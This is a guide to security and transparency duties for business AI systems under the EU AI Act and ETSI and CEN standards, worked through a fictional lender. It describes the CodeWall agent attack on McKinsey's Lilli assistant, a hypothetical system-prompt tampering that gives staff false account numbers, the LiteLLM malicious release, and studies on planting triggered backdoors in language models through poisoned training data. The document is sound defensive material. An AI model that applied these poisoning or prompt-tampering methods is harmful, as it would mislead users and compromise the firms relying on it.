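# Making business AI systems transparent and secure in practice

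## What "robust", "secure" and "transparent" require of a business AI system

A business AI system is software that a company uses in its own work and that relies on a model, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Typical uses are scoring loan applications and answering employees' questions from company documents. Customers, auditors and authorities want to see how such systems work and what they did, because they handle confidential data and influence decisions about people. The company must also stop outsiders, and some insiders, from altering a system or extracting confidential data from it.

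The same measure often serves both transparency and security. A record of which model version scored each application helps auditors, as well as investigators after a break-in. But the record also contains applicants' personal data, and a full account of how a fraud check works is useful to fraudsters. Laws and technical standards use the words "robust", "secure" and "transparent" for these requirements, but the meanings of the words vary somewhat from one document to the next.

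### Robust

A robust system keeps working acceptably when inputs contain errors, when cases differ from its training data, and when somebody attacks it. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on AI, uses the word more narrowly. Its Article 15 (European Commission, *Article 15*) covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. Robustness there means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a firm may achieve with measures such as backup systems. Cybersecurity means resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that robustness covers unintentional causes and cybersecurity covers deliberate ones.

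That distinction matters more to a lawyer than to an engineer. Suppose a scoring model reverses its decision when an applicant's monthly income changes by ten euros. A typing error can trigger the reversal by accident, and a fraudster who submits forty trial applications can find it on purpose, but the defect and the repair are the same in both cases. The wider sense, which covers both, is more useful in design work. It is also close to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, which requires designs to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure.

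The law does not set a numerical threshold for "acceptably", so for now a business has to set its own and justify it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, while the Commission's task is to encourage benchmarks.

### Secure

Security has three components. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity (prEN 18282), takes their definitions from an older general standard. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes. Integrity means that the information is accurate and complete. Availability means that an authorised user can access and use the system on demand.

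An attacker can breach an AI system's confidentiality just by studying its answers. The draft's examples include membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) and model extraction (building a copy of a model from its answers). The draft also treats the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before any user's request, as something an attacker may want to extract. Integrity now extends to the training data, because anyone who plants harmful examples there, known as data poisoning, can change a model's behaviour without changing its code. Availability requirements differ least from those of ordinary IT.

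The CEN-CENELEC draft standard states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after a firm has applied its controls. Calling a system "secure" therefore means little without specifying which attackers it is protected against and which data it protects.

### Transparent

A system is transparent when a specified audience can inspect specified information about it. For example, a lender that publishes its source code but cannot tell an applicant why it rejected her is transparent only to programmers.

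Engineers need to see the most, including prompts, failed tests and detailed logs, which also makes them the insiders best placed to leak this material. Auditors and regulators need evidence they can check for themselves, but they can examine it in confidence. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, in the amended version on EUR-Lex, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from the market surveillance authority, the national office that enforces the Act. That authority can in turn demand them from the firm. People affected by a decision need the reasons in their own case but have no claim to anyone else's data. The public usually needs less, such as what the system is for and how to report a flaw in it.

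Information that is useful to one of these audiences can be harmful if shared with another. An engineer needs the exact weight of income in a credit score to work on the system, and an auditor can use it as evidence. If the weight were published on a website, applicants could use it to inflate their applications.

ETSI's list of parties shows how easy it is to overlook an audience. It covers developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and "affected entities", but it defines the last group as individuals and technologies *not* directly affected by an AI system or its decisions. Under a literal reading, a loan applicant who never uses the scoring software is neither an end-user nor an affected entity, although she has the most to lose from a wrong score. The definition may be a drafting error, but a business that copies the list should add people directly affected by the system's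 decisions.

### An invented lender

A fictional lender with two AI systems illustrates the choices. The first system scores credit applications using a model the lender trained on 400,000 past loans, and gives applicants reasons for its decisions. The second is an assistant for the lender's 2,000 staff. It runs on a language model, searches 200,000 internal documents, and can send e-mail and open support tickets. A language model that acts through tools in this way, over several steps, is called an agent.

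In both cases the model is only one part of the system.

| Part | Credit scoring | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The lender's own, for predicting repayment | A language model from another firm |
| Prompts | None | The system prompt and each employee's request |
| Data stores | Past loans and current applications | Internal documents; a search passes the relevant passages to the model (retrieval) |
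| Tools | None | E-mail and ticketing |
| Interfaces | Application form, loan officers' screen | Chat window |
| Logs | Inputs, score, reasons, model version | Requests, passages found, tool use, answers |

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The lender is both for its credit-scoring system. ETSI likewise classifies such a firm as both "Developer" and "System Operator". No supplier will give the lender test results and instructions for its scoring model, so its own staff have to produce them. The assistant is a mixed case because another firm made the model and the lender assembled the rest.

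### Boundaries, access, hashes and signatures

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties, or parts of a system, that the business trusts differently. The lender's application form is on one, since anybody can type anything into it. A less obvious boundary runs through the assistant. When a supplier's PDF is added to the document store, a model that can send e-mail may read text from outside the company.

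Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access needed for its task. Marketing employees don't need personnel files, for example, so the assistant should not be able to fetch those files for them. The rule limits the damage when other defences fail, because an attacker who takes control of the assistant gains only the assistant's permissions.

To check that a file is unaltered, engineers compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one repayment figure among the 400,000 loans produces an entirely different string, and there is no practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Two offices can therefore compare 64 characters instead of a whole model. The weakness is in how the hash is shared, because an intruder who can replace a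 model on a server can often replace the hash stored next to it.

A digital signature closes that gap. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly these data. It is not evidence of quality, since a firm can sign a poisoned model without knowing that it is poisoned.

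### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and Articles 12, 13 and 15 apply only to those it classes as "high-risk". Nolte and colleagues point out that assessing creditworthiness is high-risk, so the lender's scoring system will have to meet all three. The assistant will not have to, as long as staff don't use it for high-risk tasks such as screening job applicants.

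According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after release, and follow its daily operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, so a lender must work out which fields serve these purposes.

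Under Article 13, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system must be transparent enough for *deployers* to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions that cover, among other things:

- the intended purpose, and the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that tests have established;
- known circumstances that could lower those levels or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
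- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate;
- measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs.

All of this goes to the firm that uses the system. A rejected applicant gets nothing under Article 13, so she has to base any claim to an explanation on other provisions.

Besides general duties on accuracy and robustness, Article 15 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs and reinforce the bias.

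None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators said they postponed the articles because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the competent authorities.

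Systems in service before the new date are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation's preamble is stricter than the article, exempting them only while their design "remains unchanged". Neither passage mentions retraining, so a lender that refits its scoring model on new loans every year would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

Other duties already apply to the assistant too. Providers and deployers must support AI literacy among their staff, whatever the system's risk class. Guidelines from the European Commission confirm that the transparency rules of Article 50, which are separate from the high-risk duties, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots and agents must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, and providers of generative systems must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Providers of generative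 systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking output.

### Which standards exist

Standards are voluntary, but a firm that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has referenced in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives 14 October as the date of its entry into force as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in order, but not the technical content of Articles 12 or 15.

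The two drafts that do address those articles appear not to have moved since the summer. prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, was sent to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, with a cover warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. It is meant for high-risk systems, though other firms can use it, and it leaves conventional IT security to other standards. The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, or prEN 18229-1, has been at the same stage since 28 May, and its forecast publication date is 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the credit-scoring deadline. The draft is still worth reading because it explains traceability, which Article 12 requires but does not define. Under the draft, logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of how a system functioned to verify that it matched the version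 released and stayed within its intended purpose.

The committees that write harmonised standards largely settle what an "appropriate" level of security is. Their work has drawn a complaint about openness. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

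Meanwhile, a business that wants a finished standard for AI security can use ETSI EN 304 223. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It applies regardless of risk class, so the lender can use it for both of its systems. The only exemption is for academics whose systems will never be deployed. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life.

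| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. awareness of threats; 2. design for security; 3. threat evaluation and risk management; 4. human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. tracking and protecting assets; 6. infrastructure; 7. supply chain; 8. documentation of data, models and prompts; 9. testing |
| Secure deployment | 10. communication with end-users and affected entities |
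| Secure maintenance | 11. updates; 12. monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13. disposal of data and models |

The principles use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They require developers to release hashes for the model components they share with others, but only recommend making it easy for humans to assess a model's outputs, for example by making the outputs explainable.

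## Listing what must be protected, from whom, and who needs to see it

ETSI's standard requires developers, system operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets, including the connections between them. ETSI's May 2025 guide to an earlier version of the standard lists datasets, models, software dependencies, hardware and system configurations. For a chatbot, it adds every customised version and the components used for retrieval.

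To choose protections, a firm also has to know what would go wrong if someone altered or leaked each asset, who could do so, and who has a legitimate need to inspect it. The firm can record this in a table with one row per asset. The lender can start by following one loan application and one staff question through its systems and listing everything they touch, including the records they leave behind.

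### Who could attack

It is easiest to sort attackers by the access they start with.

An outsider has no account but can reach whatever the lender has put on the internet, deliberately or by mistake, and can send documents that an employee may later add to the document store. A customer can also submit data for the model to score, see the decision and the reasons, and try again with different figures.

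Employees already have logins, and a few engineers can change the scoring model. Employees can also do damage without meaning to. If a developer copies 400,000 loan records to a laptop to fix a bug, someone could steal the records from the laptop as well as from the original system.

The company that runs the assistant's language model may see more than most employees do, because it receives every request along with the passages retrieved to answer it. Even an honest supplier may have intruders. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, a news report from November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent out about two million prompts containing fake secrets, and attackers used some of those secrets at three AI providers. In some cases, the prompts had included an instruction to retain no data.

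These types overlap, since an outsider who steals an employee's password gets that employee's access. The table should record what each kind of access allows, whether or not the people who have it seem trustworthy.

### The lender's table

The assets to protect include a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and determine its output. They also include credentials, the passwords and digital keys that people and programs use to log in to other systems.

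| Asset | If someone alters it | If it leaks | Who could do either | Who needs to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the scoring model | Bad loans approved, good applicants rejected | Fraudsters can rehearse applications until one passes | Engineers; an outsider with an engineer's login | Engineers; auditors and regulators, in confidence |
| Past loans (training data) | The next model learns false patterns | Borrowers' finances become public | Data staff; customers, who add records by borrowing | Data staff; auditors; each borrower, for her own record |
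| Assistant's system prompt | Wrong answers for 2,000 staff, or missing restrictions | Attackers learn the restrictions and look for gaps | Developers; anyone who can write to the database that holds it | Developers, security staff, auditors |
| Document store | False answers, or hidden instructions to the assistant | Contracts and personnel files get out | Employees who upload files; suppliers whose files they upload | Each employee, for documents the job requires; auditors, for the list of permissions |
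| Credentials | The assistant loses access to its tools | The thief can send e-mail as the lender | Administrators; suppliers that hold a key | Auditors, for the list of keys and owners but not the keys |
| Logs | An intruder can hide a break-in, or an employee a wrongful rejection | Applicants' data and staff questions get out together | Administrators; a supplier that stores logs | Investigators and auditors; each applicant, for entries about her |

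Permission to inspect an asset should not include permission to change it. An auditor, for example, has to read the weights but has no reason to edit them. In ETSI's guide, a firm with a chatbot lets only its data scientists access the prompts and retrieval data, requires a second proof of identity at login, and accepts changes only through an automated release process.

Explanations also need a row, which is harder to fill in because the lender gives them out on purpose. One applicant's reasons reveal little about the model, but a loan broker who collected ten thousand sets could work out a good deal about how it treats income, so the harm from a leak depends on how many explanations it includes. An altered explanation could lead an applicant to fix the wrong problem, or could hide discrimination from an auditor. Each applicant needs to see her own explanation, and auditors need to see enough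 explanations to check that they match the model.

### The Lilli case

In early 2026, an assistant much like the lender's turned out to be open to outsiders. Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, answers staff questions from the firm's documents. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that more than 43,000 employees can use Lilli and that it handles over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at Lilli without giving the agent a login or inside information.

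The agent found public documentation for more than 200 interfaces, the addresses at which other programs can send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them accepted requests without authentication (proof of who was sending them). One of the 22 also had a SQL injection flaw, which lets text sent as data run as a command in the database. Programmers have known about such flaws since the 1990s. CodeWall reported that its agent had read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack cost $20 in model use. At that price, a mid-sized lender can't assume it is too unimportant to attack.

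CodeWall listed what it could reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages, in plain text
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches
- 95 configurations of prompts and models, covering 12 types of model
- 728,000 files

The last item is disputed. A person close to McKinsey said the firm stored the files separately and they were "never at risk", according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. By that account, only the file names were exposed.

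CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the open interfaces the next day, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. Two days later, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said the firm had fixed it within hours. It added that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no sign that CodeWall, or anyone else without authorisation, had accessed clients' data or confidential information.

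Both accounts could be true. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian distinguishes between data an intruder could reach, data he accessed and data he took away. CodeWall's figures mostly describe the first, while McKinsey's statement is about access. Kiledjian also points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so some of its figures may be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. CodeWall has a commercial interest in large numbers. The Financial Times reports that Price is its only employee, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the hack as a calling card. McKinsey confirmed the flaw, but the figures are best read as an interested party's estimate of what an intruder could have reached.

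McKinsey's statement is also incomplete, because it covers client data but not the staff's other messages or whether anyone checked the prompts for changes.

It is also unclear whether CodeWall had permission. Price told The Stack that he considered following McKinsey's published disclosure policy to be authorisation. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's production systems. ETSI requires firms to publish a disclosure policy, and the lender can avoid a similar dispute by listing the systems that outsiders may test in its policy.

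### Why the prompts mattered

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats. CodeWall did not report changing any prompts, but it said an attacker could have done so with a single command and without releasing new software. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the agent got in through an ordinary web flaw. The flaw had a wider reach because the instructions governing Lilli's answers were editable data. D'Angelo is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which also sells AI testing, but the argument follows from the design CodeWall described and does not depend on CodeWall's disputed totals.

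If the lender had a similar flaw, an intruder could steal chats and also add a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to give a false account number whenever somebody asks how to pay a certain supplier. Employees would trust the answer because it came from their own company's tool. CodeWall wrote that such a change "leaves no log trail", which Kiledjian considers too absolute, since some firms do log changes to their databases. ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail covering how they manage prompts, and recommends that they also log changes to system prompts.

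The table should therefore have another column for where each asset is stored and which credentials give access to it. Suppose the lender keeps the system prompt and the chat logs in one database, and the chat service logs in with an account that can write to both. Anyone who takes over that account can cause the damage listed in both rows. The service only needs to read the prompt and add to the logs, so using two accounts, each with just one of those permissions, would keep one flaw from exposing both.

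CodeWall later reported problems at two other consulting firms. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes a Boston Consulting Group database that was accessible without authentication. CodeWall also said it could view nearly 10,000 conversations with an AI chatbot at Bain, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. All three reports come from the same tester, which picked its targets, so they do not show how common such flaws are.

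### From threats to measures

The lender's table shows where damage could occur, but not which weakness would allow it or what to do about that weakness. CEN-CENELEC's draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, has a method for working out both. It associates risk with the possibility that a threat will exploit a vulnerability in an asset and cause harm. The threat might be a fraudster who wants to distort the scoring model, and the vulnerability might be a training process that accepts every loan record without checking it.

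According to its contents list, the draft begins with the system's circumstances, including its assets, then covers vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, testing and documentation. The clause on vulnerabilities has a subsection linking them to threats and measures, and the clause on threats has a matching one. The lender can use such links to find threats it has no measures against, as well as measures that address no threat and may be wasting money. The draft also has an annex of AI-specific assets. The annex is normative, which means firms that follow the standard will have to apply it, so the lender should compare its own table with the final version.

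For each problem listed in Article 15 of the AI Act, from data poisoning to model flaws, the draft sorts measures under the article's five responses: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Detection means identifying attacks and attempted attacks. "Control" here means limiting and containing the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

Suppose a fraud ring takes out hundreds of small loans and repays them all early, so that next year's scoring model learns to trust applicants with similar details. Nobody has to break in, because customers create training data simply by borrowing. The lender could fill in the five responses like this:

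- Prevent: limit how many loans from linked applicants can enter the training data.
- Detect: look for clusters of near-identical borrowers before each retraining.
- Respond: stop using the new model and go back to last year's.
- Resolve: remove the suspect loans, retrain, and review the decisions that the faulty model made.
- Control: cap the amount that the model can approve without a loan officer, so that an undetected attack costs less.

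Threats to generative models have only one heading in the contents list, without the five-part division, so the lender may have to work out for itself how to respond to threats to its assistant. The assistant also needs an ordinary web security review, because the draft leaves conventional IT problems, such as the interfaces that let CodeWall into Lilli, to other standards.

### Common mistakes

Prompts and logs are easy to forget when listing what to protect, because the model cost the most. Yet logs can be the largest store of personal data in the system. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), an article from the AI lab at the Wharton business school, describes three databases belonging to the repair company Sears Home Services that had no password. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI chatbots and voice agents.

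Copies and forgotten interfaces are just as easy to miss. Backups and test environments may contain the same data as the main system with weaker protection, so each copy needs its own entry. ETSI also warns about unused functions. If the assistant's language model accepts images but the lender only needs text, the image input gives attackers another way into the system and should stay on the list until someone switches it off.

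Some tables cover only leaks, so after an incident the firm asks what data got out and never checks whether the system still behaves as it should. Wharton recommends asking "Was any model behavior altered?" and whether the firm needs to recheck past outputs. The lender can answer only if it has kept a trusted copy of the prompt and the weights for comparison.

A security team working alone may leave the inspection column blank or write "IT department" in it. Auditors then have to negotiate for access when they need it, while dozens of administrators have access they never use. Naming a role and a purpose in each cell avoids both problems.

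A table goes out of date when a system's use changes. ETSI requires firms to repeat their threat analysis whenever they introduce or update a setting. Its guide rates hidden instructions in documents as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The lender should not copy the low rating, because its assistant also reads suppliers' files and can send e-mail.

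## Checking that models, data and prompts are genuine and unaltered

If an intruder alters a model file or a system prompt, the system may keep running and still give mostly sensible answers, so the change can go unnoticed for months. To catch it, a firm has to compare each asset with a trusted record of what it should be before using it.

Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads the text of applicants' payslips and passes the monthly income to the scoring model. A supplier trained this language model, and the lender downloads it and runs it on its own servers. The assistant's language model is harder to check because it runs on another firm's machines and the lender never receives the model file.

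### From the supplier to production

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 of the ETSI standard requires the supplier to release cryptographic hashes of the model's components, so that the lender can verify the components. The supplier should sign the hashes, so that nobody can swap both the model and its hashes unnoticed. The lender checks the hashes and the signature on an isolated machine before anyone opens the model.

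Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can hide malware in a model file so that loading it runs the attacker's code. Pickle, a common way of saving objects in Python, has this weakness by design, because a pickle file is a series of steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can include running other programs. The safetensors format holds only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. The lender should accept only formats like this, and have someone review any code that comes with the model.

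After these checks, the lender signs the approved files with its own key. Its servers then need to trust only one signer, whichever supplier a model came from.

The next check comes at deployment, when a release program copies the model to the production server. This check is needed even if the download is encrypted, because the usual encryption protects a model only until the connection ends, as Sharif points out in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. An administrator could still swap the file a month later, so the server checks the signature and hashes again each time the model starts. Hashing a 16-gigabyte model at 500 megabytes a second takes about half a minute.

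If anything differs, the server should refuse to load the model and alert the security team. If it only logged a warning, the altered model would process payslips until somebody read the log. Refusing interrupts the service, so the lender needs an earlier approved version ready to load. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore "a known good state".

An intruder with full control of the server can switch off the check. A separate machine should therefore confirm that the check ran, and the people who administer the servers should not hold the signing key.

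### Signing a model

A model usually comes as a folder of files, including settings as well as weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing the whole folder, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and other firms (OpenSSF, 2025). According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software computes a hash for each file and writes the file's path and hash into a list called a manifest. The signature covers the manifest, so changing any listed file makes verification fail.

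Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, lets people sign without having to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a company login. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes, then records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person verifying a model to specify whose signature to expect and which login service should have confirmed the signer's identity. Without that step, an attacker could sign a fake model with their own account and the signature would be valid.

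The specification works with models of any format and size, according to OpenSSF, and also supports certificates and conventional key pairs. A key pair suits the lender's internal signature because the lender may not want to record each release in a public log.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the chip maker has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) adds that the specification is integrated into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. But the signing tool has developed slowly. In May 2026 the latest release was still Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its makers label "alpha", an early stage of development. If a supplier doesn't sign its models, the lender can hash the files on arrival and sign them itself,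 but this reveals only changes made after that.

### The parts list

An AI bill of materials is a parts list that software can read. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean describes it as covering components, training datasets, foundation models (general models that others adapt) and dependencies (the other software a model needs). The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first made for ordinary software and added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024.

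For the payslip reader, the list would help the lender with questions like these:

| Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Foundation model, with version and hash | Someone has found a hidden behaviour in a popular open model. Did our supplier build on it? |
| Training datasets, with sources | Someone has tampered with a public collection of payslips. Did our supplier use it? |
| Software dependencies, with exact versions | Yesterday's release of a library contained malware. Do we run it? |

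Sharif notes that neither format offers cryptographic proof that a model came from the listed parts. A supplier can sign the list and attach it to the model, and ralphbean describes a common wrapper for the two. The wrapper can also hold a signed record of how the supplier built the model. Signatures prevent others from altering the list, but the supplier may have left something out.

### When the official release is the malicious one

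Many firms use LiteLLM, an open-source program, to send requests to language models from different suppliers, so it often holds the access keys for all of them. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built and signed version 1.107.0, which stole such keys.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a master key for an internal platform that ran AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key itself. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The attacker then used the owner's access to steal tokens from two engineers.

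Normally, an engineer had to start the release of a new version, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office had to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

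The compromised LiteLLM package stayed on Python's public package index for under two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security firm Wiz's estimate that it was downloaded 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. The releases from the first, in March, may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

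A customer who verified the signature in October would have accepted the malware, because the signature was valid. A fixed version number and hash would have helped more. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that labels such as "latest" also pointed to infected copies, so a firm that always fetched the latest copy could have installed the malware without deciding to upgrade. The lender should name the exact version it wants and wait a few days before adopting a new one, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. With a parts list for each system, it could check within minutes whether it was running 1.107.0.

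### Treating prompts and settings as code

The Lilli case is a good reason to protect a system prompt as carefully as a model file. Settings need the same protection, because changing one line could let the lender's assistant e-mail people outside the company.

The lender can adopt the procedure that careful software teams use for code:

1. A developer proposes the change in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier version with its author and date.
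2. A colleague reviews and approves it, using a physical security key.
3. An automated test puts a fixed set of questions to the assistant, including requests for documents that the employee may not see.
4. The release program signs the new prompt and settings. The chat service refuses to load anything unsigned.
5. A separate program compares the prompt in use with the approved one every few minutes, and alerts the security team if they differ.

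ETSI requires version control for all assets. In provision 5.2.4-3, it also recommends logging changes to prompts and other settings that affect how the system works. Developers can share this log with operators and end-users. Neither provision mentions a second approver or a signature, so the lender would go beyond the standard by adding them.

LiteLLM's experience is relevant to the second step because its relaxed rule required two accounts, and one attacker held both. An approval that needs a physical device is much harder to fake remotely. Any change that loosens the approval rule should need approval under the old rule and trigger an alert. In an emergency, one person could be allowed to restore an earlier signed prompt, but not to write a new one.

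### A genuine model can still be poisoned

A signature proves who approved a model, but not what the model learned in training. An attacker who poisons the training data can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The payslip reader might have a matching hash and a valid signature, and work perfectly on most payslips, but report double the income when a footer contains an odd phrase.

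In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (also called weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

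The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

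The study had limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and notice, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

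Later studies support the main finding for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach an agent a hidden use of its tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but this attack needed more of them. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which tested small add-on files that modify a model, found that compromising a 7-billion-parameter model took fewer poisoned examples than compromising one with 1.5 billion.

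Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the initial training data of three models, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. The backdoor survived, and its strength grew with model size. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest (0.6 billion).

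Those results took far more than 250 poisoned documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about half a million documents by the study's figures. With 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment couldn't test whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the text. It does show that a firm can't rely on clean post-training to remove a backdoor.

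Larger models can be less vulnerable to poisoned training data than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The models in that study were very small, and the effect of size may depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

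It is safest for a business to assume that a large training set offers little protection by itself. The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and nobody has established the number for a subtle one in a leading model. None of these studies covers credit scoring. Still, a fixed number is safer than a percentage when the lender limits how many linked loans can enter its training data.

### After someone discovers the poison

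Firms usually discover data poisoning after training, if at all. ETSI therefore requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. These details are called provenance records.

Suppose a security researcher reports that an attacker controlled a website with sample payslips from 10 to 20 January. The supplier of the payslip reader finds from its records that it copied 300 pages from the site on 14 January and used them in versions 4 and 5 of the model. It can warn the customers who run those versions, remove the pages and retrain. The lender goes back to version 3 and reviews the applications that the later versions processed. If the supplier had copied the pages on 3 January, before the attack, nobody would need to act.

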